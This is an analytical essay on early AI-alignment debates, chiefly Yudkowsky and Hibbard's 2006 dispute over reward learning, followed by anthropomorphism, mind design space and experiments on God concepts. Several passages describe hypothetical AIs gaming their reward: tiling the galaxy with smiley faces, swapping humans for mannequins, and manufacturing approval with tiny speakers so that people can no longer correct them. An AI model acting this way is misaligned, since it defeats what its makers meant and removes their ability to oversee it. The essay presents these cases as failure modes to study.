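Yudkowsky used the term "adversarial attitude" for the outlook that makes it seem sensible to surround an AI with rules, and to add safeguards in case the rules fail, when nobody can be sure what the AI wants. He attributed this outlook to the instincts humans evolved for dealing with a possible enemy. He complained that far too much of the nontechnical debate consisted of people drafting wishes with endless special clauses, while others replied that the AI might misinterpret one of them.

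He pictured a wish as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations that respect the wish's spirit lie close together in the middle, and those that satisfy only its letter lie around the edges. A djinn deliberately pushes the result towards an edge, whereas a golem ends up at some poor point at random.

Someone who decides to cross a street does not worry about doing it by paving the street over. People interpret their own wishes correctly because the understanding that produced the wish also guides the action. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to give the AI that understanding, so that it would generate the same wishes itself, and he called this "unity of will". If something looked like a good idea, he wanted them to ask why it looked good and give the AI whatever had produced that judgement. Because the AI would be able to rewrite itself, he wanted it to have only features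 that it would restore if somebody deleted them.

He still wanted safeguards, because radiation might flip a bit in the AI's memory and turn it into something its earlier self would regard as unFriendly. A Friendly AI could see this danger as well as any programmer and would help build the protection. He objected to protection meant to work against the AI's will: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

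The diagnosis of anthropomorphism does not by itself settle whether an AI should be constrained. An AI may get around a barrier to reach its goals without feeling any resentment, and a resentful AI may be too weak to get past it. Yudkowsky's confidence came from his assumption that the AI would become superintelligent, after which nobody could constrain it by force. Someone working with a weaker system could agree with everything he wrote about resentment and still want to confine the system.

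His alternative also made an awkward demand on programmers, who would have to consult their own minds to learn what to build and then distrust them as a guide to how the result would behave. He predicted that the best programmers would at some point seriously try to become Friendly themselves, since a person can watch decisions build on one another only in his own mind. But he warned that unity was not "a license for anthropomorphism".

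### Hibbard's loving machines

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed another plan in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). He rejected Asimov's laws, arguing that laws are always ambiguous and that a superintelligent machine could look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines emotions instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the results into more intelligent machines as their innate values, so that human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour and human unhappiness would discourage it. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which rewards and penalties drive learning.

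Hibbard called the resulting motive love. He modeled it on a mother who values each of her children and gives the most attention to the one who needs it. He warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average happiness, because that might reward the machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Hibbard did not expect love to come with intelligence, though his plan for machines that love us might sound anthropomorphic. He wrote that machines would have "the natures we give them", not human ones, and that it would be very dangerous to give them any values in their own interests. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he attributed the selfishness of humans and animals to natural selection. He added that a machine would acquire some interests of its own because it wanted to serve people better, and that these would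 be safe because they were subordinate to human interests. Yudkowsky had said much the same about subgoals.

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) first objected that the Singularity Institute had failed to recognise the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. Later that month, Yudkowsky made a technical objection, in a message that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI rewarded for happy expressions would be satisfied by "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would appear to work as long as it was unable to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose a fight to do so. Hibbard answered that the essence of intelligence is a model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

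Hibbard revised the design the following year in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, which proposed two interacting layers of learning. One would learn to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be reinforced when the people it currently recognised as human agreed with it. The other would learn how to act, and would be reinforced by human happiness as recognised by the first layer. Hibbard thought this would be safer than a fixed recogniser because the world was changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines. He also wanted the machine to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that it would not cause later misery for the sake of immediate pleasure. He suggested that it might count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

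### Tanks and smiling faces

On 4 June 2006, Yudkowsky asked several mailing lists to look for gross mistakes in the draft of his chapter on AI and global risk (*Two draft papers*, 2006). One section quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal as an example of technical failure, in which code runs as written but does not do what the programmer thinks it does.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an old story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 photographs of trees alone. The network then correctly classified 100 new photographs. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that the story might be apocryphal. He then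 asked whether a superintelligence hard-wired to value smiles would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

Hibbard objected the next day, and the argument continued for ten days in messages headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard (2006) complained that he had never proposed a network like the army's, that a superintelligence would certainly not be fooled by a tiny smiley face, and that the draft ignored his newer work. Yudkowsky (2006) explained that he had criticised Hibbard by name because the book's editors wanted him to quote specific people. He had mostly met the views he was criticising in conversation or on email lists, but Hibbard had published one of them in a journal.

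In *Reply to AIRisk*, published online, Hibbard (2006) denied that the tank analogy fits reinforcement learning. He argued that because reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, the failure of one kind of network does not count against it. He also considered the smiley-face scenario self-contradictory, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one.

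Yudkowsky (2006) replied to the second objection on 12 June by distinguishing between telling two things apart and classifying them as people would wish. Suppose an AI's training includes three human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. Later it meets two more human smiles and three tiny smiley faces, along with galaxies and nanofactories. It can easily tell the smiley faces from the smiles. But a rule that counts all five as good fits the training as well as a rule that counts only the two smiles, and the new pictures don't show which rule the programmers meant. The AI must already have that information, and extra intelligence will not provide it, just as a network the size of a planet would still have failed in the tank story.

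In his earlier message, Yudkowsky had argued that people would not catch the mistake in time. At first, the AI would be unable to fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody would have the chance to mark them as wrong. Once it could, the vast number of smiley faces would outweigh its makers' frowns.

The distinction removes Hibbard's contradiction, since an AI might know how humans classify smiley faces and still value them. But it does not show that Hibbard's AI would value them. The training examples fit both rules, and the AI might be more likely to learn the one about human faces. Yudkowsky drew a much stronger conclusion when he told Hibbard that his proposal would destroy the world if somebody implemented it. Hibbard (2006) therefore had reason to ask for a general demonstration that reinforcement learning must fail, or at least for a scenario that used the strongest version of his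 idea.

Hibbard (2006) defended the two-layer version on 15 June. He pointed out that people constantly rely on agreement about how to classify things and agree almost unanimously about what a human is, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn the consensus. Yudkowsky had already suggested that this could go wrong if the AI counted tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

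Hibbard's own design makes this objection more serious than it sounds. The first layer learns from the agreement of those it currently recognises as human, so the AI's recogniser determines whose agreement counts. If it ever classified the speakers as human, their approval would help to preserve that classification. The revision still improves on a fixed recogniser, because people can keep correcting the AI for as long as it depends on them, but it fails if the AI can manufacture its own approval.

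Hibbard claimed only that his newer ideas were more likely to produce a friendly AI, since he did not think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever. He said he would intervene if someone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. He returned to the subject in a 2012 note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*. According to the list of his writings in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, another of his papers won the Singularity Institute's prize for AI safety that December, and he became a research associate at the institute.

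### How far Hibbard's mistake was anthropomorphic

Yudkowsky's main objection to Hibbard was a technical one about what a learner generalises from its examples. It would apply equally to a designer who had no false beliefs about machine psychology. Hibbard also named a process, training, that would put human categories into the AI, whereas the people in Yudkowsky's "Standard" discussion had expected human motives to appear without one.

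In the message of 12 June, Yudkowsky twice made the charge of projecting a human mind onto the machine. He wrote that anyone who treats "tank" or "smile" as a property of the picture itself commits the mind projection fallacy, the physicist E. T. Jaynes's name for mistaking a state of one's own mind for a property of the object. This is close to anthropomorphism, because it leads people to expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to classify things as they do. It is a fair criticism of Hibbard's first message, where he said that a superintelligence would not be "fooled", as if the pictures themselves contained the right answer. It is much less fair to his position on 15 June, when he said that the AI would learn the human consensus because it was rewarded for doing so. Hibbard also accepted a correction to his wording, agreeing that "classify in the same way humans do" was better than "recognize".

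Yudkowsky's other, more direct charge concerned Hibbard's suggestion that even an AI with a hard-wired recogniser might turn out well. Hibbard had suggested that the AI might understand that humans would be happier if they could evolve into other physical forms and still count as human, and might modify itself to allow this. Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was putting himself into the AI's shoes "empathically" and using his own brain to predict what it would do.

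Hibbard's prediction that the AI would widen its definition of a human does fit the diagnosis of anthropomorphism. A kind person would see why the definition ought to be widened, but an AI that judged the change by its existing recogniser would count people in new forms as people lost, and would have no reason to make it. Hibbard replied that he had based the prediction on the AI's values and what it could learn, but those values were what was in dispute. Still, he made the prediction in passing, about a design he had already given up, and the rest of the disagreement does not depend on it.

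### From fear to trust

In 2001, Yudkowsky used the diagnosis of anthropomorphism against people who trusted or feared AIs for bad reasons, such as trusting them to be grateful. He especially wanted to calm fears about misinterpreted wishes. He imagined a sceptic describing an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and converts the whole solar system into computing material. Yudkowsky replied that the example upsets audiences because they already know this would be unfriendly. If someone could build an AI that fully understood what the audience understands, he argued, the design might need no compromises.

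In 2006, Yudkowsky was sarcastic when Hibbard assumed that a superintelligence (SI) would not make such a mistake. "Oh, so the SI will know 'That's not what we really mean,'" he wrote. This is compatible with his 2001 reply, in which he said only that the problem would go away if someone built the right understanding into the AI. By 2006 he was stressing how hard that would be.

In a 2003 paper on ethical issues in advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. He saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that served humanity without any desire to free itself, and he thought one with a completely arbitrary goal was also possible.

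Yudkowsky's change of emphasis was partly self-criticism. He told Hibbard that AI researchers tend to call an outcome stupid when it is far from what they want, and that he had "lingered" in this error for some years. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "a legitimate example of what not to do". Six days later, he said he could not think offhand of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

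In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described a still earlier mistake. He had expected a superintelligence to be moral because it was intelligent, much as his correspondents expected one to rebel for the same reason. People who have changed their minds may exaggerate how wrong they were, but this account fits his 1999 announcement of the Singularitarian list, which did not discuss danger.

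Yudkowsky was also writing for different readers. *Creating Friendly AI* was mainly for futurists, whereas the new chapter was for a book about global catastrophes, and he told Hibbard that he needed quotations that would be clear to "the outside academic reader". When he announced the draft, he called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and asked people to redirect any links from the 2001 document to the new chapter, which was more concerned with misplaced trust in AI than with misplaced fear of it.

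## The account of anthropomorphic bias in the 2008 chapter on AI and global risk

A draft of the chapter that was to replace *Creating Friendly AI* is dated 31 August 2006. In it, Yudkowsky (2006) thanked Hibbard, among others, for comments and criticisms, although the two had quarrelled that June. The final version, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays on threats to civilisation.

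Yudkowsky had no statistics for AI comparable to those on how often asteroids strike, and no well-tested model that could rule a disaster out. He thought this made AI more worrying, because many cognitive biases get stronger when information is scarce. He opened the chapter by writing that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". Few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, so he was more afraid of somebody who felt sure the button did something else.

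Anthropomorphic bias is the chapter's first topic after the introduction because it explains the source of this false confidence. People who know only that something is an "intelligence" already have expectations about it, which their brains produce without any facts about its design.

### Ten genes at fifty per cent

In 2001 Yudkowsky had borrowed from Tooby and Cosmides the idea that a trait with many interdependent parts must be nearly universal in its species. In the chapter he put a number on it. Suppose that a trait needs ten genes, and that half the animals in a species carry each gene, independently of the others. The share of animals with all ten is:

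½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = (½)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If a trait requires ten genes and half the animals carry each gene, about one animal in a thousand has the working trait. An animal with any one of the genes has only a 1-in-512 chance of having the other nine, so the gene hardly ever helps its carrier, and natural selection barely favours it. If 90 per cent of animals carry each gene, only 35 per cent have the full set. Each gene has to reach 99 per cent before 90 per cent of animals have the trait. Two robins may therefore differ in how smooth their feathers are, but both will have wings.

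The calculation assumes that genes pass to offspring separately, and it would give a different result for genes that are inherited together on a chromosome. It also depends on sexual reproduction, which keeps reshuffling the genes. Yudkowsky wondered in a later blog post whether the rule would hold for aliens that swapped small bits of genetic material, as bacteria do.

For humans, he took the rule to mean that everyone has the same basic emotions. He cited research reporting that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. He thought, as he had in 2001, that people overlook what they share, and gave the example that an anthropologist would not excitedly report that a newly discovered tribe breathes air and tells stories.

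Yudkowsky thought the same blindness led people to underestimate AI. The word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein's advantage over other humans rather than humans' advantage over other animals. On a scale that begins with the amoeba, the range from the village idiot to Einstein fits within a small dot.

### How people predict one another

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had blamed anthropomorphism on instincts for dealing with human minds. He explained those instincts more fully in the 2008 blog post *Humans in Funny Suits*. A brain is too complicated for anyone to predict by working out what each cell will do. Instead, you use your own brain to imitate the other person's, giving it their beliefs and a faint copy of their anger, and see what you then want to do. Yudkowsky called this "empathic inference".

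Using your own mind to predict someone else's behaviour doesn't require you to believe that everybody is like you. You can be in a good mood and still predict what a furious man will do, because you have the machinery of anger and can use it to simulate his. But the method fails when the other mind has machinery you lack, or lacks some that you have. An alien with no sense of humour could watch a Marx Brothers film without any idea why people would seek out the experience. Yudkowsky told his readers not to pity the alien, because they had "never antled" (an invented verb for an experience humans lack).

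Yudkowsky suspected that several readers were already thinking of reasons why any intelligent species must evolve a sense of humour. He compared them to people who speak English very loudly and slowly in a foreign country, as if the meaning were in the words themselves and listeners only had to hear them clearly.

Yudkowsky's example in the chapter is Agent Smith, a computer program in *The Matrix*. Smith is calm and expressionless until he tells a prisoner how much humanity disgusts him, and then his face shows the ordinary human expression of disgust. A film cannot show that people outside Hollywood anthropomorphize, so Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 study of how people imagine God.

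### The monster and the torn dress

The covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect, known to fans as a "bug-eyed monster", carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky thought the artist seemed to expect the monster to desire her, even though it had a completely different evolutionary history. He thought the artist had probably never considered the monster's mind, let alone reasoned that all minds are wired in much the same way. On this account, the artist treated sexiness as a property of the woman herself, like being tall or dark-haired, and so assumed that the monster would want her.

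In a related post, *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky wrote this mistake in programming notation as "Woman.sexiness", as if sexiness were a value stored with the woman. But attractiveness, unlike height, is a relation between her and whoever is looking at her. Leaving out the viewer does little harm when viewers are much alike, but it leads to a false prediction when the viewer is an insect.

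The magazine cover illustrates the error well but is poor evidence that anybody made it, since the artists had to please human readers and may have had no opinion about what insects want. A reader called OrphanWilde raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's complaint about the humanlike aliens in *Star Trek*, in a discussion that MinibearRex (2012) opened under the title *[SEQ RERUN] Humans in Funny Suits*. OrphanWilde wrote that the complaint made sense only if the programme was trying to show what meeting aliens would be like rather than to tell stories about humanity.

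The monster example is also an odd illustration of empathic inference. An artist who never thinks about the monster's mind makes the same wrong prediction without putting himself in the monster's place, so a warning against empathic inference may not help him. Similarly, someone told to stop imagining themselves as the AI could truthfully reply that they never had. One reader of *Humans in Funny Suits* commented that a general warning not to assume aliens are like us is "very weak advice", and that it would help more to know which situations or features lead to the mistake.

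### Jaynes on coins, sugar and gods

Yudkowsky called the artist's mistake the mind projection fallacy, which he had also raised against Hibbard. Jaynes had coined the term while arguing about probability. *Mind projection*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, illustrates Jaynes's point with a coin that you toss and cover before looking. You give it a 50 per cent chance of being heads, although it is already either heads or tails. The 50 per cent describes your knowledge, so someone who has peeked will give a different figure.

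Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, argued that forgetting this can also spoil a calculation in physics. Sugar dissolved unevenly in water spreads out from the sweeter parts. Yet the water knocks each sugar molecule to the left as often as to the right, regardless of which side has more sugar, so it seems that the molecule should have no average drift.

Jaynes answered that we know it but have left it out. Suppose there was twice as much sugar just to the left of a molecule as just to the right. The molecule's next step is equally likely to go either way, but the odds are two to one that its last step came from the left, because twice as many molecules were in a position to arrive from there. Our best estimate is therefore that it has been moving from left to right, away from the side with more sugar.

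This estimate uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability based on evidence. Jaynes used it to recover Einstein's formula for the diffusion coefficient, D = (δx)²/2τ, where (δx)² is the expected square of the distance a molecule wanders in time τ. The collisions are the same in both calculations. But people who think of a probability as a physical fact feel it would be wrong to change it just because they know more, so they keep getting zero.

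Jaynes compared the fallacy to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip look like real objects moving across a large screen. The following year, in *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) described two forms of it. People may mistake something they have imagined for a real property of nature, or they may take their own ignorance as a sign that nature is undecided. He accused quantum theorists of the second mistake. That charge is contentious, but Yudkowsky's chapter does not depend on it.

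Jaynes's oldest example of the mistake about imagination was religion. People who knew nothing of physical law, but were aware of their own will, asked who caused the weather rather than what caused it, and invented gods with minds like theirs. He also wrote that no statistical test could detect randomness, just as none could detect ugliness, because both exist only in the eye of the observer.

Yudkowsky defined the fallacy as confusing states of knowledge with properties of objects. This definition does not strictly cover the torn dress, because finding someone attractive is not a state of knowledge, so he had to widen it from what viewers know to how they respond. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, a post of 11 March 2008, he widened it further to include Kant's declaration that space is flat by its very nature. Jaynes had already extended the fallacy from knowledge to responses when he mentioned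 ugliness. He had also connected it with anthropomorphism before Yudkowsky did, by counting gods with human minds as its first form.

Yudkowsky also used the idea that attractiveness is a relation between observer and observed to reason about how to predict other minds. An insect capable of science could learn to predict exactly which women men find attractive without wanting any of them. Similarly, Hibbard's AI might have known how people classify smiley faces and still have valued the faces.

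### The fallacy at one remove

In the 2006 draft, Yudkowsky imagined someone suggesting to the magazine artist that a giant male insect would be more likely to desire giant female insects. He imagined the artist replying that the insect might start out liking hard shells, but would soon notice that human women had much nicer, softer skin. The artist would add that if the insects had advanced enough technology, they would re-engineer themselves to prefer it.

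Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The artist now claims that the insect would acquire his tastes by thinking, rather than that it already shares them. But the insect has no wish to stop liking hard shells, just as the AI in *Creating Friendly AI* had no wish to adopt an instinct that conflicted with its present goals. The insect would want to change only if it already agreed that soft skin was nicer, which is what the artist has to show. Yudkowsky warned that every step in a long argument for a humanlike conclusion is another chance to slip in the assumption.

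*Humans in Funny Suits* parodies arguments that intelligent aliens would look human. In the parody, an alien must have hands to be intelligent, and therefore two legs to leave the hands free. It needs two eyes to judge distance, ears and lips to talk, and a nose because nobody would want to mate with a creature that had no face. Each step sounds a little like biology, but the person making the argument knew from the start that the alien would look like a human actor.

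The exchange with the artist does not appear in the printed chapter. Yudkowsky kept only the general warning that it is a serious error to start with a conclusion and then search for a neutral-seeming argument that leads to it.

### Biologists in evolution's shoes

Yudkowsky advised people who wanted to reduce their anthropomorphic bias to study evolutionary biology, preferably with the mathematics. Natural selection produces complicated designs without having a mind, yet early biologists often tried to predict it by asking what they would do in its place. This was the mistake he feared people would make about AI, but in biology people could check the predictions.

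*Anthropomorphic Optimism* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a post of 4 August 2008, recounts that until the mid-1960s, some biologists believed predators would limit their own breeding to avoid using up their prey. They relied on *group selection*, the idea that groups whose members hold back will outlast groups whose members do not. But within any one group, the animals that breed freely leave more descendants than the ones that hold back.

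Group selection can overcome this only under narrow conditions. In a 2007 post, *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky described a model in which altruists and selfish animals could coexist in groups of 25. If the groups doubled to 50, or the fitness lost to altruism rose to 6 per cent, selfishness took over completely. If the loss exceeded 10 per cent, altruism could survive only in groups of about five. He did not think foxes that gave up breeding could meet these conditions, and he reported that the predators in the original dispute, whose species he had forgotten, did not restrain their breeding.

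The biologist Michael J. Wade later created the right conditions in a laboratory with flour beetles and selected for small populations. The adults cannibalized eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than holding back from breeding.

Yudkowsky explained why the group selectionists had not thought of cannibalism. He described the brain as a search process that looks for options its owner will like and does not generate the rest. A member of a tribe that is running short of food might propose that each couple have only one child, but it would not occur to him to propose that everybody have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters. An option is good or bad only by somebody's preferences, just as a woman is attractive only to some viewers. Human distaste for cannibalism has no effect on natural selection, so the biologists were wrong to consider only options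 that people would like.

In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky writes that everyone would have seen the mistake if one of the biologists had said "that's how I'd do it if I were in charge of building predators". Instead, they argued that foxes which restrained their breeding would be fitter even by the standard of natural selection. In his account, they dropped the bad reasoning, kept its conclusion and gave better-looking reasons for it.

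A reader, J Thomas, objected that humans facing a shortage had thought of something like the beetles' solution when they enslaved their neighbours and castrated the men or killed the women's children. Thomas guessed that Yudkowsky had missed this because he was a good man who expected people to look for what was fair to everyone, and so had "applied anthropomorphic optimism to human beings". Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that his readers would not think of such a solution and that the group selectionists had not. He added that anthropomorphism "can just as easily be 1st-World-o-morphism and usually is".

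This concession is larger than it looks. In the chapter, he wrote that consulting your own brain "works fine" for predicting other humans, and he attributed the bias to the mental machinery all humans share. A preference for family planning over killing the neighbours' children is not part of that machinery. If people project their own social norms as readily as their human nature, the genetic argument explains only some of their mistakes.

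The story is also weaker as evidence of bias than as a warning. It shows that able scientists were wrong in a direction that most people would find agreeable, but neither the story nor anything Yudkowsky quoted from them shows how they reached their conclusions. They might simply have overestimated how strongly selection acts on groups, and their published arguments would look much the same in that case. Another commenter suspected Yudkowsky of predicting the failure of their theories after the fact.

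The idea of group selection outlasted the idea of prudent predators. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) argued against a new generation of group selectionists, who tended to declare victory. He thought they were wrong but admitted that the theory sounded like a plausible explanation of human social nature. People can evidently find the theory attractive without wanting predators to be considerate.

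### Whether the origin of a belief counts against it

In the printed chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that if the magazine artist's first image of the insect and the woman came from consulting his own brain, then anthropomorphism is the cause of his belief, "and no amount of rationalization will change that". This is correct about the belief's origin, but reasons that someone finds later can still give him good grounds for the belief. For example, someone who expected an AI to protect itself only because he would protect himself may later learn that survival is often a convergent subgoal.

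Jaynes was more relaxed about where ideas come from. He considered conceiving the right hypothesis "out of one's educated imagination" the highest form of creativity, and named Newton, Darwin and Einstein among his heroes for doing this. He thought they differed from the inventors of gods because they treated their ideas as working hypotheses and were prepared to reject a hundred of them. By this standard, people may get their ideas about AI from introspection if they then test them some other way.

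Yudkowsky's remark makes better sense as advice about how much to trust a clever argument. Suppose that a determined person will find a plausible case for his belief 90 per cent of the time if it is true, and 80 per cent of the time if it is false. A listener who started out undecided, at 50 per cent, learns very little from hearing that he has found one:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The listener's confidence should rise only from 50 to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar for any speaker who could have argued almost as well for a falsehood.

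Such a discount is right for a listener who cannot judge the argument and knows only that it exists, but anyone who can follow the steps should examine them. Yudkowsky did so in the 2006 draft by pointing out that an insect that likes hard shells would not want to change. This defeats the artist's argument regardless of where the artist got the idea. The printed chapter leaves out that objection and keeps the charge about the origin of the belief, which is much easier to answer.

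Showing that a belief came from self-projection removes only one reason for holding it. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky wrote that when he faulted people's inference, they never replied that since one of their steps was invalid, they would throw away the conclusion and "start over from scratch". He did not ask them to adopt the opposite conclusion.

### The size of mind design space

The chapter's argument ends with how many kinds of mind there could be. Yudkowsky began with how much living things have in common. Evolution preserves a gene once other genes depend on it, because most changes to it are then disastrous. Many of the genes that lay out a fruit fly embryo's body are the same in humans. ATP synthase, a piece of molecular machinery, is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria, and has not changed significantly for two billion years. Two AI designs need not be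 related in this way, so Yudkowsky thought they might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

Yudkowsky asked readers to picture a map of *mind design space*, the set of all possible minds. A tiny circle in one corner contains all humans. It lies within a slightly larger circle that contains all biological life, and the rest of the huge map is for other minds. The whole map lies within a still larger space of *optimization processes*, by which he meant anything that can hit a small target among a vast number of possibilities. Natural selection is in this larger space but outside the map, because it designs things without being a mind.

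Yudkowsky used the idea of an optimization process to explain how to make predictions without empathy. He imagined a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. As a passenger who doesn't know the streets, he can't predict any single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport. If you know which outcome a process is directed toward, and that it is good at reaching such outcomes, you can predict the result without imagining what the driver feels.

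Yudkowsky concluded that this enormous space of possibilities "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Sloman had already published a paper on the structure of the space of possible minds in 1984, as Yampolskiy (2014) notes in *The Universe of Minds*. Yampolskiy treated all minds as software and proved that there are infinitely many.

The number of possible minds, however, is little help in predicting which ones people will build. Almost all of the infinitely many possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every book in a library makes sense, because writers do not pick strings at random. To predict what is in the next book, you need to know about writers, languages and publishers. Similarly, a forecast about AI has to start from who is building it, by what method and for what purpose. If the builders mostly work within a small range of possible minds, it matters little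 how many others are possible.

The argument defeats the inference that an AI will be like us because it is a mind, but not the inference that it will probably have a particular feature because its makers copied that feature from people. We also reason from causes about one another. As LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out, you can safely assume that a human you have never met has emotions, senses and a language, because these result from the pressures that shaped our ancestors. To assume the same of an AI, one would have to find some other cause that would give it these features.

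Yudkowsky made a similar point himself in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, a June 2008 post. When people asked him what AIs would be like, he told them it was a trick question. Almost any logically consistent property belongs to some possible mind, so he wanted people to discuss what follows from a mind's particular makeup. This is good advice, but it means that the map of possible minds cannot settle what AIs will be like. It can only show why a forecaster needs to know more about an AI than that it is a mind.

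Yudkowsky next explains where such knowledge might come from. A theorem about the limits of computation shows that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program multiplies numbers correctly. Engineers nevertheless make chips that multiply, because they choose designs they understand. Likewise, an engineer only has to build one bridge that will support a 30-ton lorry, not identify which of all possible structures would. Yudkowsky replied "And yet somehow, bridges stay up" to a reader of *Anthropomorphic Optimism* who wrote that the post terrified her because everyone seemed to be tainted by the bias.

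Yudkowsky was much less hopeful about people who did not understand their own design. The chapter describes researchers who assemble an AI by piling up algorithms that happen to work, much as natural selection piled up mutations, and who believe it will be friendly without deeply understanding how it works. Yudkowsky thought their ignorance would not be deadly if they recognized it, but their mistaken confidence could be. The chapter's map of possible minds gives these researchers no reason to expect a humanlike AI or any particular inhuman motive. A critic who feels sure of a particular inhuman motive needs the same facts about the machine that the researchers lack.

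## The 1996 God-concept experiments that the chapter cited

Yudkowsky argued that people anthropomorphise without meaning to, and cited experiments on how students imagine God, one of which involved a supercomputer. In *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity*, the psychologists Barrett and Keil (1996) asked how adults think about something that fits no ordinary category, and chose God as the clearest case.

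Jewish, Christian and Muslim theologians describe God as unlimited, all-knowing and different in kind from humans. But people have only natural experience to help them imagine such a being. Barrett and Keil compared the problem to imagining what it is like to be a bat, which they thought was much easier because we know a lot about bats. Yet people talk about God easily, and in human terms. They say that God sees, or speak of the hand of God. Even the words "then God" place a being who is supposedly outside time in a sequence of events. Such language might be metaphor, or it might describe how people really imagine God.

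Two theories of religion gave Barrett and Keil reason to suspect the latter. One was Guthrie's theory of anthropomorphism as a bet. The other was the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's theory that religious ideas spread when they violate a few of our expectations about a familiar kind of thing and meet the rest. The ghosts of the Fang people of Cameroon, for example, are sentient beings with some odd properties. The God of the theologians does not belong to any familiar kind, so Boyer's theory does not easily explain why belief in him spread, unless ordinary believers picture him as a sort of superhuman.

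A believer who pictures God as a very powerful person might think this sounds childish and, if asked directly, give an answer from theology instead. Barrett and Keil called this problem "theological correctness", and because of it they used an indirect method that other psychologists had developed in the 1970s. People who hear a story fill its gaps with what they already believe, and may later remember the additions as part of the story. Barrett and Keil wrote stories that left gaps about God and looked at how students filled them.

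### The drowning boy

In one story, a boy swimming alone in a fast, rocky river gets his leg trapped between two rocks. He thinks he will drown, so he struggles and prays. God is answering another prayer in another part of the world when the boy starts to pray, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets his leg out. He reaches the bank and collapses from exhaustion.

The story leaves open whether God finished with the other prayer first, since a God with unlimited attention could have answered both at once. The students later heard the statement "God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy" and had to say whether the story had included this information, which it had not.

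Barrett and Keil accepted that an all-powerful God could choose to answer prayers one at a time. But the story does not say that he did, so a student who remembers it that way has added a human limit. Barrett and Keil therefore counted a "yes" as evidence of anthropomorphism. However, Westh (2011) argues in *Anthropomorphism in god concepts* that the words "though" and "before long" in the original story prompt readers to imagine God this way.

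Statements like this one were the *God items*. They tested whether students thought of God as a being who moves, is in a particular place, needs senses to find things out, does one task at a time, has a single focus of attention, has limited senses, or cannot separate competing sights and sounds. In another story, a jet lands so noisily that two birds cannot hear each other, and a student might wrongly remember that God could not hear them either. All seven limits concern location, perception and attention, not what God wants.

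The *base items* tested memory for the ordinary facts of each story, such as "The boy was swimming alone". The eight stories were about 100 words each and had 44 base items and 22 God items in total. The correct answer was "yes" for 21 of the base items and "no" for all the God items.

Some of the statements test for anthropomorphism better than others. In a story about a woman who prays aloud in a cave, one false statement is that God had already left when she woke up. Anyone who accepts it has given God a location. Another false statement is that God heard her prayer and helped her. It is false only because the story describes God as responding to the prayer and never mentions hearing. A student could easily accept it while using "heard" to mean "knew about".

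### What students professed and what they remembered

The 52 participants in the first study were university students aged 17 to 28. They included Christians, Jews, Hindus, Buddhists, Baha'is, and many atheists and agnostics, so Barrett and Keil asked everyone to use their own idea of God and assume that God exists.

Twenty-two participants heard the stories about God and received a questionnaire about their beliefs, which 18 completed. In their answers, they described a God with almost no human limits. Seventeen of the 18 agreed that God can read minds, knows everything and can do several mental activities at once. Everyone who answered said that God need not be near something to see or hear it. Three-quarters said that God is everywhere, most of the others said that he is nowhere, and nobody said that he is in one place at a time.

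The students heard the stories on a cassette. After each one, they answered three questions about its main character and the likely sex and age of its author. These questions gave them time to forget the exact wording, which some people in a pilot study had remembered better than the story itself. Then they heard the statements and had about two seconds to respond to each.

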